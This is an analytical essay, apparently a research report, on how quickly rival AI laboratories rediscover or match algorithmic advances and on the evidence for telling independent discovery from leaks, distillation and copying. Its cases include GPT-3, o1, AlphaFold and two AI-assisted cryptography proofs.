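Barnett infers that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow rival countries' algorithmic progress much, but Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute could slow it substantially. The two studies conflict less than these conclusions suggest, because Barnett counts ideas, most of which may be minor, while Gundlach and colleagues weight ideas by how much compute they save at large scale.

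### Cheap ideas that came late

If hardware explained the timing of discoveries, cheap ideas would appear early. At least two didn't.

One is the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Most earlier networks passed each neuron's summed input through an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, where the gradient nearly vanishes. ReLU replaces the curve with max(0, *x*). Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 reached a given training error six times faster with ReLU. They took it from a 2010 paper by Vinod Nair and Hinton. Similar functions were much older, but most researchers had kept using S-shaped curves.

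The change reduces the computation in each step, so nobody needed modern hardware to try it. In the early 1990s, the Bell Labs group needed three weeks to train one network. A sixfold speed-up would have cut this to three and a half days. The gain may have been smaller in the networks of that time, but one trial run would have shown how large it was, and the group had good reason to want faster training.

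Memory-efficient attention also came years after the hardware for it was available. Google's paper on it appeared in December 2021, four and a half years after the Transformer paper, and used about a twentieth as much arithmetic. The eight GPUs used for the first Transformers could have done that work in about six and a half hours at full speed, or roughly a day in practice. Lack of demand explains part of the delay. Early Transformers translated single sentences, and a 50-word sentence needs only 2,500 attention scores, so there was little need to save memory. But long texts were a familiar problem well before the paper appeared, and the main trick had been public since 2018.

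The correction to OpenAI's scaling rule is more ambiguous. Byrnes suggests that it came late because the error hardly mattered until training runs were huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs. DeepMind's experiments did use about a third of GPT-3's training compute. However, Pearce and Song later obtained nearly the same exponent from five tiny models, which a university group could have trained in 2020. They knew what answer to expect, so their small experiment was more convincing than it would have been earlier. Byrnes's first reason is stronger, because at GPT-3's size the right rule would have saved about 40% of the compute, which is easy to miss when nobody is looking for it.

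Diffusion models also waited five years, but better chips arrived in the meantime, so the delay doesn't clearly count against the hypothesis.

These cases are hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the hypothesis, which Byrnes associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In 2018 Christiano thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and other software of 2017, could nearly match that year's best results in about three years. That may be true of the field's overall performance, since a field can come close to the best possible result while missing several useful tricks, but it is a poor way to predict when somebody will find a particular trick. Compute and data limit how early a group can show that an idea works, but the actual date also depends on whether anyone tries it.

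### Who can rediscover an expensive idea?

The number of groups that could rediscover an idea depends on how much the decisive experiment costs. If only three rivals can afford it and each has a 10% chance of finding the idea in a year, the chance that at least one does is 27%. If a thousand small groups can afford it and each has only a 0.2% chance, the chance that at least one does is 86%. Both calculations assume that the groups search independently. An idea that is cheap to test can therefore be harder to keep secret than an expensive one, even if each group is much less likely to find it.

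Many ideas are easy to think of but take a lot of resources to confirm. A university group may publish a promising result on a small model without learning whether the gain holds at a thousand times the scale. A large company can find out, and may keep secret only which published ideas are worth using. Only rivals with similar resources can work that out for themselves.

Epoch AI argues that laboratories with the most compute probably also have the advantage in finding new methods. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they still had to pay for experiments despite what they learned from others. By the earlier calculation, a tenfold shortfall puts a laboratory about 20 months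 behind in the experiments it can afford. If the leader publishes, the poorer laboratory can skip most of the search, so secrecy hurts it more than it hurts a rich rival.

Epoch AI also points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. This is weaker evidence that discovery needs compute. In a footnote, Epoch AI concedes that the ideas may not have required much of it, and Rosenfeld's group published its joint scaling law before OpenAI did, using only small models. The richest companies also attract talent, with early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic about twice those at DeepSeek after adjusting for prices. In Barnett's table 29 of the 36 innovations came from industry, including many cheap ones, which suggests that staff and motivation matter as well as chips. (The count may overstate industry's share, since companies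 tend to cite their own work.)

A shortage of compute can also lead a laboratory to ideas that richer rivals neglect. Epoch AI notes that a company with little compute has more reason to try a risky method that might save a lot of it, whereas a failure in a very large training run wastes more compute. DeepSeek developed both GRPO and multi-head latent attention under this pressure. But the experiments for multi-head latent attention used about half as much compute as training GPT-3, so even a laboratory that is poor compared with OpenAI can run tests far larger than most universities can afford.

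The cost of such tests is rising. Barnett found that, among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount needed grew about 2.5 times a year, while the compute a dollar buys grew only 1.3 times, so the cost nearly doubled each year. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times GPT-3's training compute. The largest companies' budgets have grown even faster, so they could still check each other's ideas, but most of the groups that could have afforded the original Transformer experiments could not afford to do so.

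## How long do rivals take to match an AI advance?

Few groups can afford the largest AI experiments, but those few often match each other's systems within months. The measured lag depends heavily on which events mark its start and end.

### Where to start and stop the clock

Researchers can measure a rival's lag from when the first group makes an advance internally, announces the result, or publishes the method. The lag can end when the rival's system performs as well, when the rival has the same method working, or when the public can use the rival's version. To learn how long secrecy protects an idea, one would want the time from the first group's discovery until a rival has the method. Laboratories rarely reveal either date, so most published lags measure the time between public releases.

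GPT-3 is one of the few models with estimates of its undisclosed development dates. In a study for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier guesses that OpenAI finished training it around October 2019 and held back the paper for about four months. The paper came out on 28 May 2020. DeepMind finished training a better model, Gopher, in December 2020 but didn't announce it until a year later. Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, in May 2022.

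| Clock stops when | From the end of GPT-3's training | From GPT-3's publication |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind has a better model (December 2020) | 14 months | 7 months |
| DeepMind announces that model (December 2021) | 26 months | 18 months |
| Meta releases a copy of GPT-3 (May 2022) | 31 months | 23 months |

It took even longer for a model clearly better than GPT-3 to become freely available to download. In November 2022, 30 months after GPT-3's publication, Cottier was 90% confident that there was still no such model.

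### Cases still open when the data end

If nobody has matched an advance by the end of a study, researchers know only the minimum lag. Leaving out such cases, or treating the end of the study as the date of a match, makes rivals look faster than they are.

Suppose rivals match three of five advances, after 3, 6 and 12 months, and the other two are still unmatched after 8 and 24 months. The median of the three finished cases is 6 months. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, also counts each open case for as long as anyone has observed it:

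- At 3 months, a rival matches one of the five advances, which leaves 80% unmatched.
- At 6 months, a rival matches one of the remaining four, which leaves 80% × 3/4 = 60%.
- At 12 months, only two advances are still under observation and a rival matches one of them, which leaves 60% × 1/2 = 30%.

The share of advances still unmatched by rivals first falls below half at 12 months, so the median lag is 12 months. This is twice the median among advances that rivals have already matched.

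The method assumes that the open cases are otherwise like the rest, but some are open only because nobody has checked for a match. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test how well models can attack them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved its hardest range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had yet to test other companies' models on that range, so in December 2026 OpenAI's lead could have been anything from zero upwards. A rival may also have matched an advance without announcing it. In April 2021 GPT-3 still looked unmatched, though DeepMind had finished Gopher months before.

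### What slowed the copies of GPT-3?

Cottier spent about 500 hours examining nine language models, including GPT-3, and consulted some 30 experts. He concluded that the main barrier to building a model like GPT-3 was access to compute, followed by expertise in training very large models. Data and algorithmic ideas were much smaller barriers, because data was cheap by comparison and most of the ideas were public.

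| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Part of the saving comes from Meta's chips, which could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. Cottier estimates that compute costs 16 times as much as salaries in an average project of this kind, with a 90% interval of 3 to 81 times.

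Money could make up for some missing skill. Cottier thinks only the top three to seven laboratories could have copied GPT-3 with about $2 million for compute, because a group with that budget could make few mistakes. With $10 million, about four people might have been enough, if they had two years' experience of training large language models between them. He was 85% confident that no university, very small company or independent group had publicly built such a model alone by mid-2022. EleutherAI tried, using compute donated by a cloud company, but got only as far as a 20-billion-parameter model.

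Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers. Cottier thinks they were held up because they hadn't realised how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably larger models improved. He ranks publicity about GPT-3 (the announcement effect) as the strongest accelerator of later projects, ahead of donated compute and free training software. Geoffrey Irving told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, but that GPT-3 gave the effort an extra push within the organisation.

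A large company could have done without the published details much more easily than without the news that GPT-3 worked. OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings, such as learning rate, that researchers choose before training. Cottier estimates that this saves a group copying the model about 8% of its compute, which would be roughly half a million dollars on Meta's budget. It saved EleutherAI about a month. OpenAI did not release its training code, and the lack of public code delayed EleutherAI by an estimated two months and Meta by two weeks.

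### How soon would someone else have built GPT-3?

If OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its scaling laws, Cottier thinks another group would have needed about six months more to discover either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the laws behind it. His 90% interval is 1 to 18 months. He also estimates that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, with an interval of 5 to 17 months. That figure is a weighted average of three guesses:

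| Basis | Expected date | Months after GPT-3's publication | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
| The same trend, allowing for a model ten times above it | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| A remark by one researcher | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

The sum is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months.

These estimates are weak evidence. The three guesses differ widely, and two of them lie outside the 5-to-17-month interval that Cottier derives from them. The average trend describes typical models, whereas GPT-3 was among the most expensive of its time. Cottier estimated the allowance for expensive models by eye from a graph, and the researcher made the remark in passing. Cottier acknowledges that the interval should be wider because two of the guesses use the same data.

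Even a good estimate of what experts expected wouldn't show when a rival would have acted. The six-month figure is a direct estimate of that, but it rests mostly on judgement. With a delay of one month, secrecy would have achieved almost nothing, while 18 months would have given OpenAI time to train a successor. Cottier warns that many of his conclusions rest on reasoning and intuition, and that all his cases come from one narrow field.

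Rosenfeld's group published a scaling law covering both model size and data four months before OpenAI's scaling-law paper, so a version of the law would have been public without OpenAI. Cottier thinks GPT-3 arrived early mainly because OpenAI was willing to spend far more on compute than others were. A rival might have known the law and still not spent that much.

### Gaps between models in 2026

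From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. It measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average gap of three months over nearly three years.

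The measured gap also depends on what counts as matching. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times using random resamples of the scores. It counted an open model as matching a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open model that meets this standard may well be weaker than the closed one. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models.

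The leading model on the index changes often. GPT-4 led for 352 days, and according to Epoch AI, the 17 models that led between then and June 2026 did so for a median of about seven weeks. But a new leader can come from the same company as the last one. OpenAI held the top place for 194 days with two models, o1-mini for 96 days and then o1 for 98. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

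Tests of hacking skill give similar lags. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, an open model that Zhipu released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On short tasks that each test a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate index and estimates a lag of six to seven months for the later GLM-5.3.

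In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step cyber range that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that by mid-May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, also finished the range, two to three months after the closed models. Nobody defends the network in this test, so finishing it doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-protected company.

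If catching up means equal performance, however, Kimi K3 had not caught up. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5, according to TechInformed. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws.

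### Why a gap between models is not a gap between ideas

A model's score depends on compute and data as well as ideas, so a rival that knows all of the leader's methods might still be behind because it has fewer chips. Epoch AI points out that a company that learned all of a new model's methods on its release day would still need to train its own model, which might take three months. On that assumption, most of a four-month gap could remain even if nobody kept secrets.

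A rival can also reach a high score without working out the method behind it. In distillation, a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's written reasoning, and the model then solved 55.5% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with the 44.6% that OpenAI reported for o1-preview. Because the small model only had to imitate R1's outputs, a developer could train one like it without knowing how to produce that reasoning by reinforcement learning.

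Copying R1 in this way takes only about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax could have collected around 100 billion tokens. Michael Kratsios, an American science adviser, made a similar accusation against Moonshot, and The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's uneven results give the accusation some support. If it is true, Kimi K3's short lag on "The Last Ones" partly measures how fast a company can copy a rival's outputs, which is weak evidence of how fast it finds the rival's methods.

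The gap between two models can also overstate how long a secret lasted, because a rival may have the idea but not yet have built it into a product. Such gaps are therefore useful for judging who can do what, and when, but they are weak evidence of how long an algorithmic secret lasts.

### Advances that took longer to match

The longest lags involve systems that rivals knew about but took many months to match. In most of these cases the central idea was already public, so something other than not knowing the idea must have held the rivals back.

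DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the European champion in October 2015, but DeepMind didn't reveal this until its paper appeared in January 2016. Facebook had already described a program that used the same general approach, combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The first rival at about AlphaGo's level was probably Tencent's Fine Art, which won the main computer Go tournament in March 2017, 14 months after the paper. The two programs never played each other, so this comparison is rough.

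Compute was the most likely obstacle to matching AlphaGo. AlphaGo improved by playing huge numbers of games against itself, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from such games. Facebook rebuilt AlphaGo Zero's method within seven months of the October 2017 paper, but needed about 2,000 GPUs to do it, and few companies had a reason to spend that much on a board game.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead on Epoch AI's index on 29 February 2024, about eleven and a half months after GPT-4's release. Google had claimed in December 2023 that its Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Counting from that claim would shorten the lag to under nine months, but customers couldn't use Gemini Ultra until February 2024.

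Compute again looks like the main obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 2, released four months after GPT-4, used less than a fifth as much training compute. But in December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than GPT-4 with about a sixth of its compute. Rivals in 2023 could presumably also have matched GPT-4 with less compute if they had known how to use it as well as DeepSeek later did.

On 15 February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could read a million tokens at once, when its main rivals offered 200,000 or fewer. Alibaba took nine months to offer a million-token model, in November 2024, and OpenAI took 14 months, with GPT-4.1 in April 2025.

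The most likely cause of the delay was the cost of serving million-token inputs to customers, many of whom didn't need them. A missing idea is an unlikely explanation, because two days before Google's announcement, a group at Berkeley had posted a paper on an open 7-billion-parameter model that also accepted a million tokens. The model was far weaker than Gemini, but the paper explained how to train it by spreading one long text over many chips.

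AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. DeepMind announced on 30 November 2020 that it had won a prediction contest with the system, but didn't publish the full method and code until 15 July 2021. David Baker's group at the University of Washington posted RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, in mid-June 2021. That was six and a half months after DeepMind's announcement and one month before its publication. Epoch AI uses this case as evidence that a small academic team can largely reconstruct a breakthrough from limited public information.

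A closer match took longer. OpenFold, an academic copy with about the same accuracy, appeared in June 2022, 19 months after DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2. Expertise was probably the obstacle, since AlphaFold 2 combined many unusual components that all had to work together. Data can't have been, because the Protein Data Bank is public. Researchers also had less need for a copy once DeepMind had released its own trained model.

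A rival matched AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, within months, although people sometimes cite it as a system that went unmatched for much longer. DeepMind published a detailed description in May 2024 but withheld the code until November. By September, a start-up called Chai Discovery had released Chai-1. It reported a success rate of 77% on a standard test of drug-like molecules, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. Withholding the code therefore delayed an equivalent by at most four months.

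In November 2022 Meta published Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private before they move. Over 40 online games against people, it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. No rival is known to have matched this result in the full game against human players. In 2025 an academic group described DipLLM, which did better than Cicero in a version of the game without negotiation.

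Data was one obstacle for rivals, because Meta had trained Cicero on messages from about 40,000 human games obtained from a Diplomacy website. But Meta released the code, and general language models soon became much better at conversation. Probably hardly anyone tried to match Cicero. Diplomacy had few commercial uses, and after ChatGPT came out eight days after Cicero, most companies had more urgent things to work on.

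### Lags compared

The obstacles in the table are judgements, since rivals seldom explain why they were late. The table includes o1, whose announcement gave other companies a reason to try its method. GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 each appear twice because their lags differ so much depending on where the measurement stops.

| Advance | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag | Likeliest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
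| AlphaGo | Paper, January 2016 | Fine Art reaches about the same level, March 2017 | 14 months | Compute |
| GPT-3 | Paper, May 2020 | DeepMind trains Gopher, December 2020 | 7 months | Not seeing the value of scale |
| GPT-3 | Paper, May 2020 | Meta releases OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months | Compute, then expertise |
| AlphaFold 2 | Contest result, November 2020 | RoseTTAFold comes close, June 2021 | 6.5 months | Expertise |
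| AlphaFold 2 | Contest result, November 2020 | OpenFold equals it, June 2022 | 19 months | Expertise, then less need |
| Cicero | Paper, November 2022 | No known match in the full game | More than 3 years | Lack of interest |
| GPT-4 | Release, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus scores higher, February 2024 | 352 days | Compute, then expertise |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro's context | Announcement, February 2024 | Alibaba offers a million tokens, November 2024 | 9 months | Cost of serving |
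| AlphaFold 3 | Paper, May 2024 | Chai-1 equals it on one test, September 2024 | 4 months | Expertise, without the code |
| o1 | Announcement, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 equals it on AIME, January 2025 | 130 days | No reason to bet on the method |
| "The Last Ones" | Mythos Preview finishes it, April 2026 | Kimi K3, an open model, also finishes it, July 2026 | About 3 months | Unclear |

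## How can independent discovery be told from hints, leaks and copying?

The time a rival takes to catch up doesn't show how it did so. In the 130 days between o1 and R1, DeepSeek could have invented the method independently, followed hints in OpenAI's announcement, or trained on o1's answers. Secrecy could have slowed the last two but not prevented the first.

### Degrees of dependence

Between full independence and copying there are several degrees, which differ in what the second group received from the first.

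| Degree | What the second group received | Example | What secrecy can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full independence | Nothing, and the groups share no recent source | Seki and Bernoulli | Nothing |
| Shared source | Nothing, but both groups read the same earlier work | The three flow matching papers | Nothing, unless the earlier work is secret too |
| Announcement effect | The news that something works | Teams that companies formed after seeing o1's scores | Helps only if the company hides the result as well as the method |
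| Leaked or disclosed details | Some facts about the method | OpenAI's statement that o1 learned by reinforcement learning | Helps if staff say less and fewer people know |
| Training on outputs | Answers from the finished product | Small models trained on R1's reasoning | Hiding the method doesn't help, but limiting access to the product does |
| Copying | The method, code or weights | MoCo's use of SimCLR's extra network | Stops copying from papers, but not by staff who change employers |

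Only full independence and a shared source meet the definition of independent discovery. The other degrees don't form a strict order, because one leaked sentence may reveal a rival's method, while a company that trains on the rival's answers may match the rival's scores without learning the method.

### How an announcement helps rivals

An announcement can help a rival without revealing anything about the method, because it changes which projects look worth funding. Suppose a project costs $10 million and success would be worth $100 million. If a company thinks the project has a 5% chance of working, the expected return is $5 million and it should spend the money elsewhere. If a competitor then shows that it can be done, the company may raise its estimate to 50%, which makes the expected return $50 million.

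Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister first ran a mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy did it 46 days later. But Landy had already come within a few seconds of the mark several times, so he might have broken it that summer anyway. Similarly, DeepSeek might have developed its reasoning model without the example of o1.

A rumour that a rival has succeeded can be enough to prompt a research effort. Reporter.gr's *Η σύγκρουση μεταξύ χρημάτων και ασφάλειας προκαλεί μια τεράστια κρίση*, which relays a 2026 Wall Street Journal report, describes a successful effort at a rival of Anthropic that began after people claimed online that Anthropic had already managed something similar. The programmer Simon Willison suggests that just knowing an unpublished mathematical solution exists might lead others to spend millions of dollars on AI to find it first. If he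 is right, this effect is growing, because a company can put AI systems to work on a problem much faster than it can hire a team.

### Evidence and its weaknesses

Copying is easier to prove than independence. A stolen file proves copying, but no document can prove that nobody passed on a hint.

A preprint's date shows that a group had its result by then, but not how much earlier. Dates are most useful when the gap between two papers is too short for the second group to have done the work after reading the first paper, as with the 37 days between CLIP and ALIGN. A gap of several months is consistent with either independent discovery or copying.

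Dated code, training logs and notebooks go back further than papers and would settle many disputes, but companies rarely release them. Researchers can also set the dates in their own code repositories, so these records are much stronger evidence if an outsider has held them, as the Protein Data Bank holds protein structures.

A citation proves that a group knew of earlier work when it wrote that version of its paper. Authors often add citations when they revise, so the first version is better evidence of what they knew at the start. A missing citation is only weak evidence that they didn't know of the earlier paper, because they may have forgotten it or preferred not to mention it.

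Shared arbitrary choices are among the best signs of copying. Two groups may reach the same answer because it is right, but they are unlikely to make the same unnecessary choice or mistake. After GPT-3, for example, several companies trained large models on about 300 billion tokens. However, both groups may have taken the choice from a third source. In December 2024 users noticed that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT. DeepSeek might have trained it on ChatGPT's answers directly, or its training data might have included web pages that contained them.

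Different derivations of the same result are evidence of independent discovery, but a second proof is much easier to find once somebody knows the result is true. Someone who copied the result also has a reason to look for a different proof.

Authors' moves between employers explain why three companies had assistants trained with RLHF in 2022. But such moves show only that someone could have carried an idea with them, and researchers who have never worked together can still talk at a conference.

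Testimony is often the only evidence of when somebody had an idea. It is most credible when it goes against the witness's interest, as when Meta's researchers credited a hobbyist with position interpolation. People's beliefs about their rivals are less reliable. According to one second-hand account, OpenAI's staff wrongly thought before o1's release that other leading companies had already worked out something similar.

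### Papers that later authors cite together

Michaël Bikard, a professor of strategy at the business school INSEAD, looks for multiple discoveries in the citations of later scientists, who usually have less at stake than the discoverers. According to INSEAD Knowledge, critics attacked the 1922 list of multiple discoveries for being vague about what counts as the same invention. In *Idea Twins* (2020), Bikard in effect leaves that judgement to later scientists. If they often cite the same two papers within the same brackets, he takes this as evidence that both papers contain the same idea.

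According to Clancy, Bikard's program found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The paired papers have similar wording and came out close together, often back to back in the same journal issue. Editors sometimes print papers this way to acknowledge a joint discovery. Bikard uses the pairs to study why one version of an idea succeeds and the other doesn't, much as other researchers use human twins.

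The method is better at identifying papers that share an idea than at showing that they were independent. Authors might cite InstructGPT and Anthropic's 2022 assistant in the same brackets, although both teams included people who had worked together on RLHF. The method could also miss real independent discoveries, because some authors cite only one of the three flow matching papers, and nobody can cite a method that a company never published.

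### What did o1's followers take from OpenAI?

All the companies that followed o1 knew from OpenAI that its method worked. The dispute is over how much more they had from OpenAI.

Jesse Hoogland argues in *o1 a technical primer* that OpenAI had disclosed enough to "tightly constrain the space of possibilities". The announcement attributed o1's abilities to reinforcement learning on its chain of thought. Noam Brown, one of the developers, added that o1 had worked out for itself how to correct mistakes and try other approaches, which ruled out designs that program these habits in. That left Hoogland with four kinds of method, all of which include some way of checking answers.

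Public statements can save a team a lot of time by narrowing its search. Suppose there are 40 possible approaches, only one works, and each takes a month to test. A team that tests them in random order will need about 20 months on average. If public statements rule out all but ten, the average falls to between five and six months.

But the facts were not enough to identify the right approach. According to the primer, the computer scientist Sasha Rush, whose analysis it draws on, thought o1 most likely learned from rewards for individual steps. DeepSeek tried such rewards and gave them up. A reader of the primer also warned against relying on isolated sentences in an announcement written for marketing.

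The earlier leaks about Q*, which Interconnects attributes to researchers' excitement at the first results, seem to have helped rivals much less than access to o1-preview did. By using the model, rivals could learn things that weren't in any of the rumours.

The more serious accusation is that rivals trained on o1's answers. The Information, citing one unnamed person who had spoken to OpenAI researchers, reported that the researchers believed some developers were doing this. In January 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused DeepSeek of it, but he gave no details of OpenAI's evidence, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had hidden o1's full chains of thought, but Fortune pointed out that the model's visible step-by-step answers might have been enough to train a rival. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026),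 OpenAI made a broader accusation in a memo to American lawmakers, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work.

DeepSeek told reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It conceded that its base model had trained on web pages, some of which contain text generated by OpenAI's models. *Nature* published these exchanges with the R1 paper.

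DeepSeek published GRPO before o1 came out, which gives DeepSeek's account some support. But GRPO doesn't show that DeepSeek had already thought of training a model to write much longer chains of thought, which was the important step.

DeepSeek's success with reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B is stronger evidence, because that model came out before o1 and can't have been trained on o1's published answers. Epoch AI also doubts that imitation fully explains reasoning models, because learning to reason in many settings typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning.

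DeepSeek had a method that could work without o1's outputs. This doesn't prove that it kept those outputs out of R1's training data, and outsiders can't check because DeepSeek hasn't released that data. Public evidence shows that DeepSeek knew o1 had succeeded and knew a few facts about o1's method, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek trained R1 on o1's answers. DeepSeek's training logs from the summer of 2024 could show whether it was already working on long chains of thought before OpenAI announced o1.

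### Two proofs submitted three hours apart

In July 2026, two teams submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography 3 hours and 18 minutes apart. The papers were *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth and Sahai, 2026) and *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates* (Ragavan, 2026). Both teams had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, according to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*.

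Unclonable encryption hides a message in a quantum state that a thief can't usefully split between two accomplices. The accomplices learn the key only after the split, when they can no longer communicate. If the message is one bit, they can both be right half the time by agreeing on a guess in advance. The proofs show that they can do hardly any better against an efficient scheme that doesn't need the extra assumptions earlier schemes did.

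The key is a list with one instruction for each qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit. Each instruction is for the receiver either to ignore the qubit or to measure it in one of three ways, called X, Y and Z. Each measurement gives +1 or −1, and the product of the results is the message.

| | Ananth and Sahai | Ragavan |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted (Pacific time) | 10:35 a.m. | 1:53 p.m. |
| Use of the model | A system that has AI models propose and criticise solutions | A conversation in two-hour stretches, with human feedback |
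| Keys allowed | Those that measure the first qubit by X or Y | All except the one that ignores every qubit |
| Number of keys for 10 qubits | 524,288 | 1,048,575 |
| Highest chance that both accomplices are right | 52.2% | 51.6% |

Ragavan calls the two constructions and proofs "essentially identical", but there is strong evidence that neither team copied the other. The teams made different arbitrary choices about which keys to allow, and they proved one important lemma differently. Neither paper was public when a doctoral student who knew both sides noticed the overlap, and three hours is too little time to copy and write up such a proof.

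The teams did have shared sources. Seyoon Ragavan and Amit Sahai had both heard a speaker raise the question that month at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. Anne Broadbent and several colleagues had also published a similar scheme. Just before posting, Prabhanjan Ananth remembered seeing the scheme that the model proposed. Ananth and Sahai say their construction is the one Broadbent's group had published, while Ragavan says that earlier scheme used a much smaller set of keys. The teams later merged their papers.

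More duplicates soon followed. *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2026) lists four concurrent papers on unclonable encryption. Two generalise the July result, and the other two prove similar theorems connecting two notions of security.

### Independence when researchers share a tool

The July proofs count as independent discoveries because neither team knew of the other's work. But the teams' chances of success were not statistically independent, since both relied on the same model.

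Suppose a model can solve one open problem in ten, and gives the solution to anyone who asks. If ten groups ask it about the same problem, the chance that any of them gets a solution is 10%. If they had worked separately, each with a 10% chance, it would have been 65%. But if one group gets a solution from the model, the other nine will too, whereas with separate searches each of them would still have only a 10% chance.

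For secrecy, the relevant probability is the chance that a rival succeeds after the first group has. If a company finds an idea with a model that its rivals can also use, its lead may last only until one of them asks the model the same question. But models don't reliably give the same answer, and Ragavan had to steer his towards a simpler kind of proof. A new way to train a language model also needs experiments, which a rival may not be able to afford.

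Shared tools also weaken the usual evidence. Ragavan's model found the proof in the sixth round of work, and he told Scientific American that only two weeks and a day had passed since the idea formed. A three-week gap between two such papers would once have been good evidence of independence, but now it would leave plenty of time to copy. A copier could also ask a model to prove the result in a different way.

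Different models may find the same proof too. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. According to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, Anthropic made its announcement a few hours after OpenAI and said its model had reached an almost identical proof on 16 October, the same day as OpenAI's.

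If those dates are right, neither company would have gained a lead over the other by hiding the proof. But the dates come from the companies themselves, and OpenAI had outside experts working on its proof for ten days before the announcement, so news of it could have spread. Both companies say they checked their proofs with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. That can show that a proof is correct, but not when or how a company found it. Dated logs from Anthropic, confirmed by an outsider, would be much better evidence.

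## What do unpublished techniques do to estimates of secrecy's value?

Dated logs can settle a priority dispute only if someone knows there is something to dispute. Secrets that no rival ever finds are missing from the record, so secrets look shorter-lived than they are, and the error can be large.

### Secrets that nobody finds again

Suppose half of all hidden ideas are easy, so that rivals find them after half a year on average, and the other half are hard and take five years on average. The waits are exponential, which means that the chance of a rediscovery next month is the same however long the idea has already been hidden. An observer counts only the ideas that a rival finds within two years:

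| | Easy ideas | Hard ideas | All ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average wait | 0.5 years | 5 years | 2.75 years |
| Share that rivals find within two years | 98% | 33% | 66% |
| Average wait among those | 0.46 years | 0.93 years | 0.58 years |

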